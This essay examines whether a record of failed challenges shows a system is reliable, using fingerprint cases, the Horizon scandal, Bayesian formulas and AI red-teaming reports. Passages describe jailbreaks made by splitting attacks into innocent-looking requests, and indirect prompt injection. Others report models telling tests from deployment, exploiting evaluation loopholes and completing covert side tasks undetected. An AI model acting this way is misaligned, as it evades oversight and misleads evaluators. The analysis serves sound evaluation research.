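# Treating the absence of successful challenges as evidence that an AI system is reliable

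## What the inference says and where it is used

When people cannot check a system themselves, they often take it to be reliable if others have had the chance to show that it goes wrong and nobody has succeeded. Judges reason this way about forensic methods, and prosecutors about accounting software. AI companies come close to the same inference when they report how little their testers found. Logicians call the general form an argument from ignorance, and it can be fallacious or reasonable depending on the case. For example, an engineer's report of no cracks in a bridge is much stronger evidence if the engineer walked the length of the bridge than if they looked from the far bank.

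In its plainest form the inference runs:

1. People have been free to challenge the system.
2. No challenge has succeeded.
3. Therefore the system is reliable.

The second premise describes a clean record, meaning a history with no successful challenges. A challenge is an attempt to show a fault, and it succeeds only if the relevant judge, tester or public accepts it and it goes on record. A record therefore stays clean if every challenge is either rejected or left unrecorded.

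Reliability here means how often the output is right in the conditions of use. Researchers can measure it by giving the system cases to which they already know the answer. The FBI and the nonprofit Noblis did this for fingerprint examiners in 2011. According to the National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, they found a false positive rate (matches declared between prints from different sources) of 0.1% and a false negative rate (true matches missed) of 7.5%. Such rates depend on the conditions. Cole, Garrett and Judson (2025) report in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Wilson Center for Science and Justice* that a presidential science council later concluded the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI study, and 1 in 18 based on a study by another crime laboratory. A clean record doesn't provide an error rate, because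 it counts successful objections rather than errors.

### Fingerprints, software and AI models

A federal court in Indiana accepted the forensic version of the argument in 2000. The prosecution had a partial fingerprint from a gun, and the defendant, Wade Havvard, asked the judge to exclude an expert's opinion that the print was his. Havvard argued that examiners had no fixed standard for calling a match and no reliable measure of their error rate. In *United States v. Havvard*, Hamilton (2000) admitted the opinion. Hamilton reasoned that courts had been testing the method for "roughly 100 years", with liberty and sometimes life at stake, and that if two fingers were ever found to share a print, the news would spread through the legal world "at the speed of light". Hamilton considered this history far more valuable than a peer-reviewed article, and called the error rate "vanishingly small"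 when the method faces "fair adversarial testing and challenge".

Hamilton gave reasons to expect that a fault would have surfaced: both sides can examine the same two images, and a single unexplained difference is enough to defeat a match. But the argument shifts between two claims, that no two fingers have identical prints and that examiners match prints correctly. The news that would travel at the speed of light is the discovery of two fingers with identical prints. An examiner who wrongly matches a smudged fragment to a suspect makes a mistake that is much less likely to be noticed, and this is the kind that could have convicted Havvard. Hamilton answered, correctly, that another qualified examiner could always recheck the images, but this doesn't show how often anyone did.

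Judging by the FBI study eleven years later, the conclusion may have been roughly right, but the century of trials did not show this. The government had told Hamilton that the method's error rate was zero. Neither federal prosecutors nor the fingerprint profession now holds that position, as Cole and colleagues point out. But prosecutors still argue from the method's history in court. In the State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), they wrote that the judicial consensus behind fingerprints, which rests partly on a "strong track record", "speaks volumes". Rabner (2026), in *State v. French G. Lee*, still ordered a reliability hearing.

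The software example comes from Britain, where the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, its accounting system. In 2010, Seema Misra's defence blamed Horizon, but a jury convicted her of theft. Post Office staff shared the news in an email with a subject line ending "ATTACK ON HORIZON". Smith (2010) replied "Brilliant news" in *Regina v Seema Misra*. Benjamin (2010), in *Email from Marilyn Benjamin to Jones David M*, credited the win partly to the expertise of a witness from Fujitsu, the company that ran the software. Staff evidently took the verdict as clearing Horizon. Appeal judges later quashed the conviction. The Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Seema Misra* summarises the case.

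AI companies produce clean records through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the company finds the fault before somebody else does. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards against misuse in hacking and sent over 6,500 requests. Another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts.

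Anthropic did not draw the full inference, adding that it did not expect the safeguards to be perfectly robust. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used stronger words, calling the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than an earlier one and writing "We know this" from its own offline tests and from internal and external testing. This comparison is easier to support than a claim of safety, because testers can run the same attacks on both models and count how many succeed. The problem arises when a reader takes "nothing critical found" to mean "safe".

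### Unchallenged, challenged in vain, or beaten off the record

A record can show no successful challenges because nobody challenged the system, because people challenged it and lost, or because they won and the win was never recorded. Defenders of a system often fail to distinguish these cases, which differ greatly as evidence that the system is reliable.

During Hamilton's century of testing, fingerprint evidence seems to have gone largely unchallenged. *Fingerprints*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the years just after the ruling, reports that defence lawyers almost never used fingerprint experts of their own and that most prosecution experts did not even face vigorous cross-examination. Everyone in the courtroom took the match for granted. Garrett (2009) found much the same across forensic science in a study of trials of innocent defendants. In 82 of them, or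 60%, prosecution analysts gave testimony that misstated the data or had no data behind it, and defence counsel rarely cross-examined. These trials are not a representative sample, so the 60% is not an estimate of how common bad testimony is in general. But they are good evidence that when testimony is bad, the other side usually does not challenge it.

A failed challenge is stronger evidence of reliability than no challenge, but how much stronger depends on who made it and with what. Two sets of testers tried Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of the model above, before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic said that outsiders in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting faults) had worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, as VKTR reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, took only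 a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

The two results are compatible. The institute's jailbreak did not extend to complete, long attacks, and the institute warned against treating the time it took as a measure of how robust the safeguards are. But someone who had heard only about the 1,000 hours would have thought better of the model than someone who had heard about both results.

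Successful challenges that never reach the record are harder to spot, but Hamilton's opinion contains a trace of some. Hamilton observed that the defence had offered no evidence "even of any errors", then a few lines later cited a forensic textbook on how defence experts had undermined the prosecution "in a great number of criminal cases" by exposing faulty procedures or human error in fingerprint work. Those defendants had presumably won something. Hamilton attributed such errors to individual examiners and did not count them against the method itself.

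### The links between a fault and a recorded challenge

For a real fault to end up as a recorded successful challenge, several things have to go right one after another:

1. Someone notices that the output is wrong.
2. That person can inspect the system, or enough of it to find out why.
3. They can afford to act, in money, in time and in what they stand to lose.
4. They have the skill to show the fault, or can hire it.
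5. They persuade whoever decides.
6. Somebody records the result where later users will find it.

If any link fails, the fault remains but doesn't appear in the record. If each of the six links holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, only about half of real faults reach the record (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), and 90% seems high for most of the settings above.

Software errors are hard for a branch manager in Misra's position to notice, because a shortfall on the screen looks the same whether a software error caused it or somebody took the money. To tell the two apart, the manager needs the system's internal records, which belong to the other side in the dispute. After the trial, the Post Office complained about the number of disclosure requests from Misra's lawyers.

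The New Jersey prosecutors opposed a reliability hearing, arguing in part that it would be "costly and time-consuming" for the State. The defendant was accused of two restaurant burglaries, one of them for $168 in cash. If a hearing is a burden to a state government, few defendants facing charges of that size will ever request one with experts of their own, and the record will stay free of successful challenges whether or not fingerprint evidence is reliable.

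A challenge can be correct and still fail to persuade the judge. In January 2002 the federal judge Louis Pollak ruled that fingerprint identification had not had proper scientific testing. About six weeks later, after a second hearing, he reversed the ruling with the words "I disagree with myself". Nearly 40 judges had considered the question since 1999, and after his reversal all of them had come down on the same side, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A count of these final rulings would not show that a careful judge had at first found the objections convincing enough to act on.

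In AI testing, the company whose model is being tested often decides whether a challenge succeeded. For example, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one of them the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic may well be right about all 11, and it published enough of its reasoning for others to dispute it. Still, the result "no critical jailbreak" reflects Anthropic's judgment about what counts as one, as well as the model's behavior.

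Judgments of how serious a jailbreak is can differ sharply. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The government responded with export controls. Anthropic judged the same bypass minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, two companies could get the same transcripts from the same tests and publish different records.

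The following sections first discuss how much a clean record should change anyone's belief when some of these links are weak. They then cover courts and appeals, where challengers tend to lack access, money or expertise, followed by AI testing and deliberate attempts to supply the missing links.

### When the system is better than its checkers

All of this applies to any system, but it matters more for AI because the first and fourth links depend on the gap in ability between the system and the people checking it. Most adults can spot a mistake in a short sum, but finding an error in a long proof or ten thousand lines of code takes a checker nearly as good as the author. As models improve, fewer people will be able to check their work, and objections could stop even if the models keep making errors.

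OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human red teamers on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. If both figures count the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded and the humans failed in at least 71% of them. A company relying on the humans alone would then have seen no successful attack in 87% of the scenarios, even though a better attacker could succeed in most of those.

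The model's own behaviour can also interfere with the first link. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This matters for the inference because a model whose mistakes fewer people can catch will build up the same clean record as a model that makes fewer mistakes.

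Scalable oversight methods let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each debater can look for faults in the other's case and has a reason to do so, whereas most defendants' lawyers in a century of fingerprint trials lacked the ability, the reason or both.

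## How much a clean record should change belief

A clean record is stronger evidence of reliability when the challengers had the ability and the reason to find faults. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of a clean record if the system is unreliable by the probability of one if the system is reliable. A ratio of 1 means a clean record is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. A ratio of 0.01 means an unreliable system is a hundred times less likely than a reliable one to have a clean record, so the record is strong evidence of reliability.

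Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the system is unreliable, which are the odds before anyone looked at the record multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.

### Calculating the ratio

Suppose that people have used a system in n cases. Let d be the detection chance, the probability that one case would have produced a recorded successful challenge if the system were unreliable. Each case then leaves the record clean with probability 1 − d. If the cases are independent, all n of them leave it clean with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Assume for the moment that nobody ever succeeds in challenging a reliable system, so that its record is certain to be clean. Then:

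Likelihood ratio = (1 − d)ⁿ ÷ 1 = (1 − d)ⁿ

The detection chance, d, depends on each step between a fault and a recorded challenge. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accounting system has featured in 100 court cases. If the system is unreliable, there is a 0.5 chance in each case that it makes an error and somebody notices. Provided the earlier steps went right, the chance is 0.2 that this person can inspect the system, 0.2 that they have both the money and the skill to show the fault, 0.5 that they persuade the judge, and 0.5 that somebody records the result where later users will find it. Multiplying the five numbers gives d = 0.005 per case.

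If an unreliable system has a 0.5% chance of being successfully challenged in each case, it would have a clean record after 100 cases 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If a reliable system would always have a clean record, someone who started from even odds should now think there is a 38% chance that the system is unreliable (0.61 ÷ 1.61), only 12 percentage points lower than before.

Now suppose instead that five well-funded experts, with full access and a fair judge, each tried to show a fault, and each had a 0.5 chance of finding one if it existed. An unreliable system would survive all five challenges about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so if all five fail, the chance that the system is unreliable falls from 50% to about 3%. It would take about 690 of the weaker cases to match those five challenges.

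Because d is a product, raising one low factor can increase it substantially. If everyone who noticed an error in the 100 court cases could inspect the system, and nothing else changed, d would rise from 0.005 to 0.025. The same clean record would then lower the chance that the system is unreliable to 7% instead of 38%.

Confidence after seeing the record also depends on the starting odds, so someone may be confident in the system even though the record contributed little. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance of unreliability would end up at 6% after the 100 weak cases. They could truthfully mention the system's clean record, but they were nearly as confident before they looked at it.

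"Unreliable" also needs to be defined by an error rate. A system that is wrong in half of its cases gives challengers many more chances than one that is wrong in one case in a thousand, so a clean record that nearly rules out the first may be almost no evidence against the second. The number of tests an AI developer needs also depends on the error rate to be ruled out, as a later section calculates.

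### When reliable systems lose challenges too

The assumption that nobody ever succeeds in challenging a reliable system is too generous to the inference. Reliable systems make some mistakes, and judges sometimes uphold challenges that are wrong. Let f be the chance that one case produces a recorded successful challenge even though the system is reliable. The ratio becomes:

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − d) ÷ (1 − f))ⁿ

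With f = 0.001, the 100 weak cases leave a 40% chance that the system is unreliable, so the correction is small. If f equals d, the ratio is 1 for any number of cases, so the clean record is no evidence of reliability.

If f is larger than d, a clean record counts against the system. This could happen if companies with reliable systems tended to publish their errors while companies with unreliable ones settled complaints privately. With f = 0.02 and d = 0.005, a hundred clean cases should raise the chance of unreliability from 50% to 82%.

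A record can also be too clean to believe. If fingerprint casework had the 0.1% false positive rate of the FBI study, a laboratory that compared 10,000 pairs of prints from different sources would declare about ten false matches, and the chance of it declaring none would be about 1 in 22,000. So if the laboratory has no false match on record, by far the most likely explanation is that some occurred and nobody caught them. Over enough cases, a total lack of recorded errors is mainly evidence about how well people were catching errors, whereas Hamilton counted the lack of evidence of errors in the method's favour.

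### Shared blind spots

The formula treats cases as independent, but they often aren't. Judges follow earlier rulings, and testers reuse one another's attacks. If the second tester copies the first tester's method, the first tester's failure makes the second's more likely, so counting both as full challenges overstates the evidence.

In the extreme case the challengers have a shared blind spot, a fault that all of them would miss for the same reason. Let b be the probability that, if the system is unreliable, its fault lies in such a blind spot. Then:

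Likelihood ratio = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but b stays constant. The table shows the chance that the system is unreliable after different numbers of failed challenges, starting from even odds with d = 0.5.

| Failed challenges | No shared blind spot | 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
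| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

The last column stays above about 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2), however many further challenges are made. The five expert challenges now leave six times as much doubt as before, although the experts are just as good and have done the same work.

By the same formula, if the system is unreliable despite the five failed challenges, there is an 89% chance that the fault is in the challengers' blind spot and an 11% chance that they missed it through bad luck. A sixth challenger of the same kind would therefore add almost no evidence. Five challenges from each of two groups with independent blind spots would lower the chance that the system is unreliable to 5%, compared with 17% for ten challenges from one group.

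In practice nobody knows b, and the challengers can't estimate it from their own failures, because they can't distinguish a fault they cannot see from the absence of a fault. The information has to come from outside, and one source is a different sort of challenger. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in many scenarios where human red teamers had failed. Another source is seeded faults, which are known errors planted to test whether the challengers find them. A later section covers this method.

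### What philosophers have asked of an unrefuted claim

Philosophers disagree about how much confidence to place in an unrefuted claim, and most of their disagreements are about which terms of the formula matter.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought we could rely on a belief if nobody accepted the invitation, or if somebody did and failed, though he added that this left us well short of certainty. But under the formula, the two outcomes count very differently as evidence. An invitation that nobody accepts is evidence only if there is reason to think that someone who could find a fault would have come forward. If people stay away because they can't afford to come, d is close to zero, and the lack of challengers is almost no evidence, however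 long the invitation stands.

Mill was arguing against the silencing of opinions, so he needed to show only that confidence in an opinion requires an open invitation to challenge it, not how much confidence that invitation justifies. He also observed that when people trust "the world" to correct them, each of them means "the part of it with which he comes in contact", such as his party, his sect or his church. People in such a group can share a blind spot. Similarly, if a company invites only testers with the same training and tools, they may all miss the same faults.

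The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory earns "corroboration" only by surviving sincere and severe attempts to refute it, so merely inviting challenges would not be enough. A test is severe, roughly, if the theory predicts a result that would surprise someone who did not already accept it. Popper also held that repeating the same test adds less and less corroboration, while a new kind of test can add much more, which fits the table above. But he would have rejected the inference from a clean record to reliability, because he thought corroboration describes how a theory has performed so far and gives no probability that it is true or will keep performing well. Critics replied that this leaves no reason to prefer a well-tested bridge to an untested one. Anyone deciding whether to use a system has to draw the inference Popper rejected, and using the formula at least requires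 them to state their starting odds.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's emphasis on severe tests but allows conclusions to be drawn from them. Under her severity requirement, data support a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed the claim as false, if it were false. For a clean record, this is the probability that an unreliable system would have faced at least one successful challenge, or 1 minus the probability that it would have a clean record. That probability is 39% for the 100 weak court cases, which is too low by any reasonable standard. It is 97% for the five expert challenges, but a 20% chance of a shared blind spot lowers it to 78%, and adding more such challenges could not raise it above 80%.

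Unlike Bayes' rule, Mayo's requirement does not involve starting odds, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose there was only a 1% chance to begin with that the system was unreliable. The 100 weak cases lower this to 0.6%, and using the system may be sensible on Bayesian grounds, but Mayo would say that the cases have barely tested it. When a defender cites the record as the *reason* for confidence, Mayo's standard seems fairer, because nearly all of the confidence in this example was there at the start.

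Even the weak cases provide some evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to examine the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", with fossils as his example. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would be evidence that they had a common ancestor, then looking for one and failing to find it must be at least slight evidence that they did not. That evidence is very weak, because few animals leave fossils and people dig up few of those, so the failure is almost as likely with a common ancestor as without one. A ratio of 0.61 is similarly weak evidence. It is wrong to dismiss such a record entirely or to cite it without any estimate of d.

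Many users of a system have never seen a record of challenges to it, and know only that they haven't heard of any problems. Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, analyses this kind of reasoning. It works only if other people are looking in the right area and reporting what they find, their reports reach the person drawing the inference, and enough time has passed for this to happen. Hamilton's remark about news travelling at the speed of light depends on the same conditions, which would plausibly hold if two fingers had the same print, but not if one examiner made a mistake.

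The condition about time is easy to forget because d, as defined above, omits it. Someone following Seema Misra's case would have heard in the months after her conviction that a challenge to Horizon had failed, but only years later that appeal judges had quashed the conviction.

Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, held that some arguments from ignorance are good. If a railway timetable lists every train and shows none at noon, a traveller can conclude that there is no noon train. The argument works because the list is complete, which in the formula means a detection chance close to 1. Walton also recognised arguments that rest on the burden of proof. A court acquits a defendant if the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even if the judge suspects that the defendant did it. The formula doesn't cover such arguments, because the burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence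 and leaves open what is probably true. A rebuttable presumption that a computer was working properly has the same limitation. It may be a convenient rule for running trials, but cases in which nobody rebutted it don't count as tests of the computer.

### Two conjectures that nobody could refute

Mathematics comes close to ideal conditions for treating a clean record as evidence. Anyone can inspect a conjecture for free, refuting a famous one makes a mathematician's career, and everybody eventually accepts a correct refutation, so the links should hold there if they hold anywhere. Two conjectures about the limits of computers had been open to challenge under these conditions for more than twenty years when AI settled both in October 2026.

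The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method is fundamentally faster than trying them all. Under their hypothesis, every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each additional variable multiplies the work by a constant factor.

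The second conjecture is Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the best answer even slightly better than a standard method does, unless a huge class of hard problems turns out to be easy.

Experts have cited failed attempts as support for conjectures that certain problems are hard. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, noted that more than 50 years of researchers' best efforts had barely improved on brute force for 3-SAT and similar problems, and called it reasonable to conjecture that this was their true difficulty. Bill Gasarch drafted a blog post on several such conjectures at about the same time and published it two years later as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For each conjecture, the first reason he gave to believe it was that lots of people had tried and failed.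 He added that this "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

His co-blogger Lance Fortnow had also been careful in the 2016 Computational Complexity post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the Unique Games Conjecture or a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either in the near future.

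That forecast held for ten years. Then, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results it published on a single day. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can work. The algorithm also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis too, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026).

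Until that month, both conjectures had survived every attempt by the same community of experts to refute them, though only one was true. The chance of refuting the false one must have been tiny, despite decades of being open to challenge, because the human challengers were not finding the idea they needed.

Humans could follow the idea behind the refutation. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity. This suggests that people had been looking in the wrong places, or had stopped looking. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, in its coverage of an OpenAI proof, that experts and students might spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If so, each failed challenge can discourage the next, and further years without a refutation then add less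 evidence.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to have needed an idea further from existing work. Aaronson quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years trying to prove the conjecture, in which she said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Human experts were also poor at predicting when such an idea would arrive. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls thinking in January 2026 that a proof was 10 to 20 years away.

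AI also refuted two other conjectures in Gasarch's draft that autumn. One was that no algorithm could find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps, and Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. The other was that no algorithm could find shortest paths in a network in substantially fewer than n³ steps, and Anthropic found one that takes about n^2.9995. With three conjectures refuted and one proved, Gasarch put his score at 1 for 4. This score doesn't estimate how often long-standing conjectures fail, since it covers only ones that AI had just settled. But Gasarch had regretted in the draft that the three conjectures since refuted lacked a further argument available for the most famous one, that P does not equal NP, which has not been refuted. The argument is that if 3-SAT had a truly fast algorithm, so would every problem in a vast class.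 He found this more compelling than the failed attempts to find such an algorithm.

The refutations also leave intact the narrower claim that nobody was about to find a method that was fast in practice. An exponent of 1.9992 is hardly different from 2 in practice, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Decades of failure were reasonable evidence for the narrower claim. They were much weaker evidence about every possible algorithm on inputs of every size, where no experiment could have exposed the fault. An AI system's clean record is likewise weaker evidence of how it will handle inputs unlike the ones challengers could try.

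How long a record has lasted also means little unless we know who was challenging it. The best known exponent for multiplying two large grids of numbers was about 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371 in August 2026. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 that October, so 36 years of small improvements had not shown that the limit was close. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) that he would believe 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days. He chose the number because a famous long-jump record had lasted 23 years, and he changed years to days because the new challengers were AI systems. He was joking, at least in part, but 23 days of attempts by the AI systems of late 2026 may well have been better evidence than the 36 years before them. He reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that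 OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is optimal.

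## When defendants cannot inspect the software

Defendants can rarely inspect the computer system that produced the evidence against them, whereas anyone can look for a flaw in a mathematical conjecture. The Post Office's prosecutions over Horizon are an unusually well documented example because a public inquiry later obtained internal papers from the Post Office and Fujitsu.

### How Horizon turned errors into debts

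The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most Post Office branches. Their staff entered each sale and payment at a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt and, in hundreds of cases, as evidence of theft or false accounting.

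Some software errors raised the amount of cash that the Post Office's Horizon system expected a branch to hold, although no extra cash had arrived. In 2015 a subpostmaster dealing with the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000. The screen did not respond to the first key press, so the subpostmaster pressed the key three more times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and £24,000 appeared to be missing.

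That error was fairly easy to spot, because the same amount appeared four times. Other errors left a shortfall with no visible explanation. A subpostmaster could look back through a few weeks of the branch's own transactions, but Fujitsu held the full audit data and the log in which its engineers described known errors. The Post Office could request audit data from Fujitsu, and paid extra for requests beyond an annual quota.

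Horizon could do great harm even if it rarely failed. Suppose that 12,000 branches each balanced their accounts every month for ten years, and that Horizon created a false shortfall in one account in 10,000 (a made-up rate). That would be 144 false shortfalls in 1.44 million accounts. Horizon would be very reliable in an average month at an average branch, but the Post Office prosecuted people who had shortfalls they couldn't explain, and nearly all of the 144 would be in that group.

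### Convictions as evidence for the software

One early challenger did see some records. After the Post Office dismissed Julie Wolstenholme, who ran a branch at Cleveleys in Lancashire, the dispute went to a county court, which had the two sides share an expert, Jason Coyne. He read the logs of 90 calls from the branch to the helpdesk. In early 2004 he reported that 63 were without doubt about system failures, and that the technology in the branch was clearly defective. The Post Office settled for £187,000 on confidential terms. Subpostmasters who came to court in the following years had no way of knowing that an independent expert had already agreed with them.

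The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000 at his branch in Bridlington. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so he represented himself, and he had no expert. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Papers obtained by the inquiry show that the Post Office's solicitors cared less about recovering money than about defending Horizon and deterring other subpostmasters from making the same allegations.

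Seema Misra came closer to testing Horizon properly. She had lawyers and an expert, Charles McLachlan, who could study the data the Post Office handed over and suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, and when they did not get them, they asked judges to stop the case, but the judges refused. At the trial in October 2010, the prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was a robust system in use at thousands of branches. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, testified for the prosecution and answered McLachlan's theories one at a time. McLachlan could only suggest possible faults because Jenkins was the only person in court who knew which faults had really happened.

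Days before Misra's trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a report by Jenkins on a newly discovered error that affected about 60 branches. According to notes of a meeting between the Post Office and Fujitsu, staff in an affected branch would believe that their accounts had balanced. The notes also included a warning about the effect on pending court cases if the error became widely known. The error was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it cannot have caused her shortfall. But the Post Office did not tell her lawyers about it, although it would have helped her answer the suggestion that users would notice if Horizon went wrong.

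Misra was sent to prison while pregnant, and a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the verdict would keep other defendants off the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". It probably did. Each conviction made the next defendant's lawyers more likely to advise a guilty plea, and when a defendant pleaded guilty, nobody examined the software. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting in return for the Post Office dropping a theft charge. One condition was that she would not blame Horizon.

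In June 2012 Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, met a group of MPs who were worried about Horizon and, according to the minutes, told them that every prosecution involving the system had so far "found in favour of the Post Office". This was untrue, since juries had acquitted several subpostmasters, as the inquiry's barrister pointed out to her in 2024. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office itself prosecuted roughly 700 people over the Horizon years. If each had a one in a thousand chance of proving a fault in an unreliable system, that system would still have had about an even chance of a clean record (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

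The Post Office relied on the absence of proven faults, but its managers had also considered and rejected an independent review, an obvious way to find some. In an internal paper of August 2010, two months before Misra's trial, Rod Ismay wrote that the Post Office would have to disclose any such review in court. If people thought it doubted its own system, he warned, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed", and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison.

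### What a court found once it had access

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, most of them former subpostmasters, sued as a group with money from a litigation funder. They hired Coyne, the expert from the Cleveleys case. They also obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted handing over. A judge, Peter Fraser, then spent months considering whether Horizon worked.

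Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that its errors could create false shortfalls without the system alerting subpostmasters. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. He considered the later versions more robust, especially the one introduced in 2017.

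The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, had argued partly from statistics that Horizon handled so many transactions, and known errors affected so few, that errors could explain only a tiny share of what the claimants said they had lost. Fraser rejected the calculation because he thought its assumptions were unsound. One difficulty with any such argument is that it treats the claimants as a random sample from all branches, when they had come forward because something had gone wrong.

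This access was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal costs and the funder's share left the claimants about £12 million between them. In a House of Lords debate, Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent over £100 million defending Horizon (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A subpostmaster accused of taking £20,000 could not have paid for a case like this alone.

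Fraser's findings led to appeals, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. By then her lawyers had seen legal advice from July 2013, which the Post Office had kept for more than seven years before it reached them. In it, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that Jenkins had known of errors and failed to tell the courts about them. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in Volume 1 of its report (2025) that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could go wrong. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

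Most of the software that Fraser examined was software that defendants had failed to discredit over the previous two decades. Few systems with clean records are examined this thoroughly, and the results suggest that there had been almost no chance of detecting faults in the earlier cases.

### The English presumption that computers work

English law once required proof that a computer was working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a document produced by a computer was admissible only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction could not have affected the document.

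In 1997 the Law Commission, a public body that recommends changes to the law, proposed that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Courts would then return to an old common-law rule and presume that "mechanical instruments" had been in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Commission took this to cover computers. Stephen Mason, who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, objects in an article for *Counsel* magazine that the rule treats software like hardware. Most computer failures are software failures, and faulty software can keep producing figures that look normal, whereas a broken machine often stops or behaves oddly.

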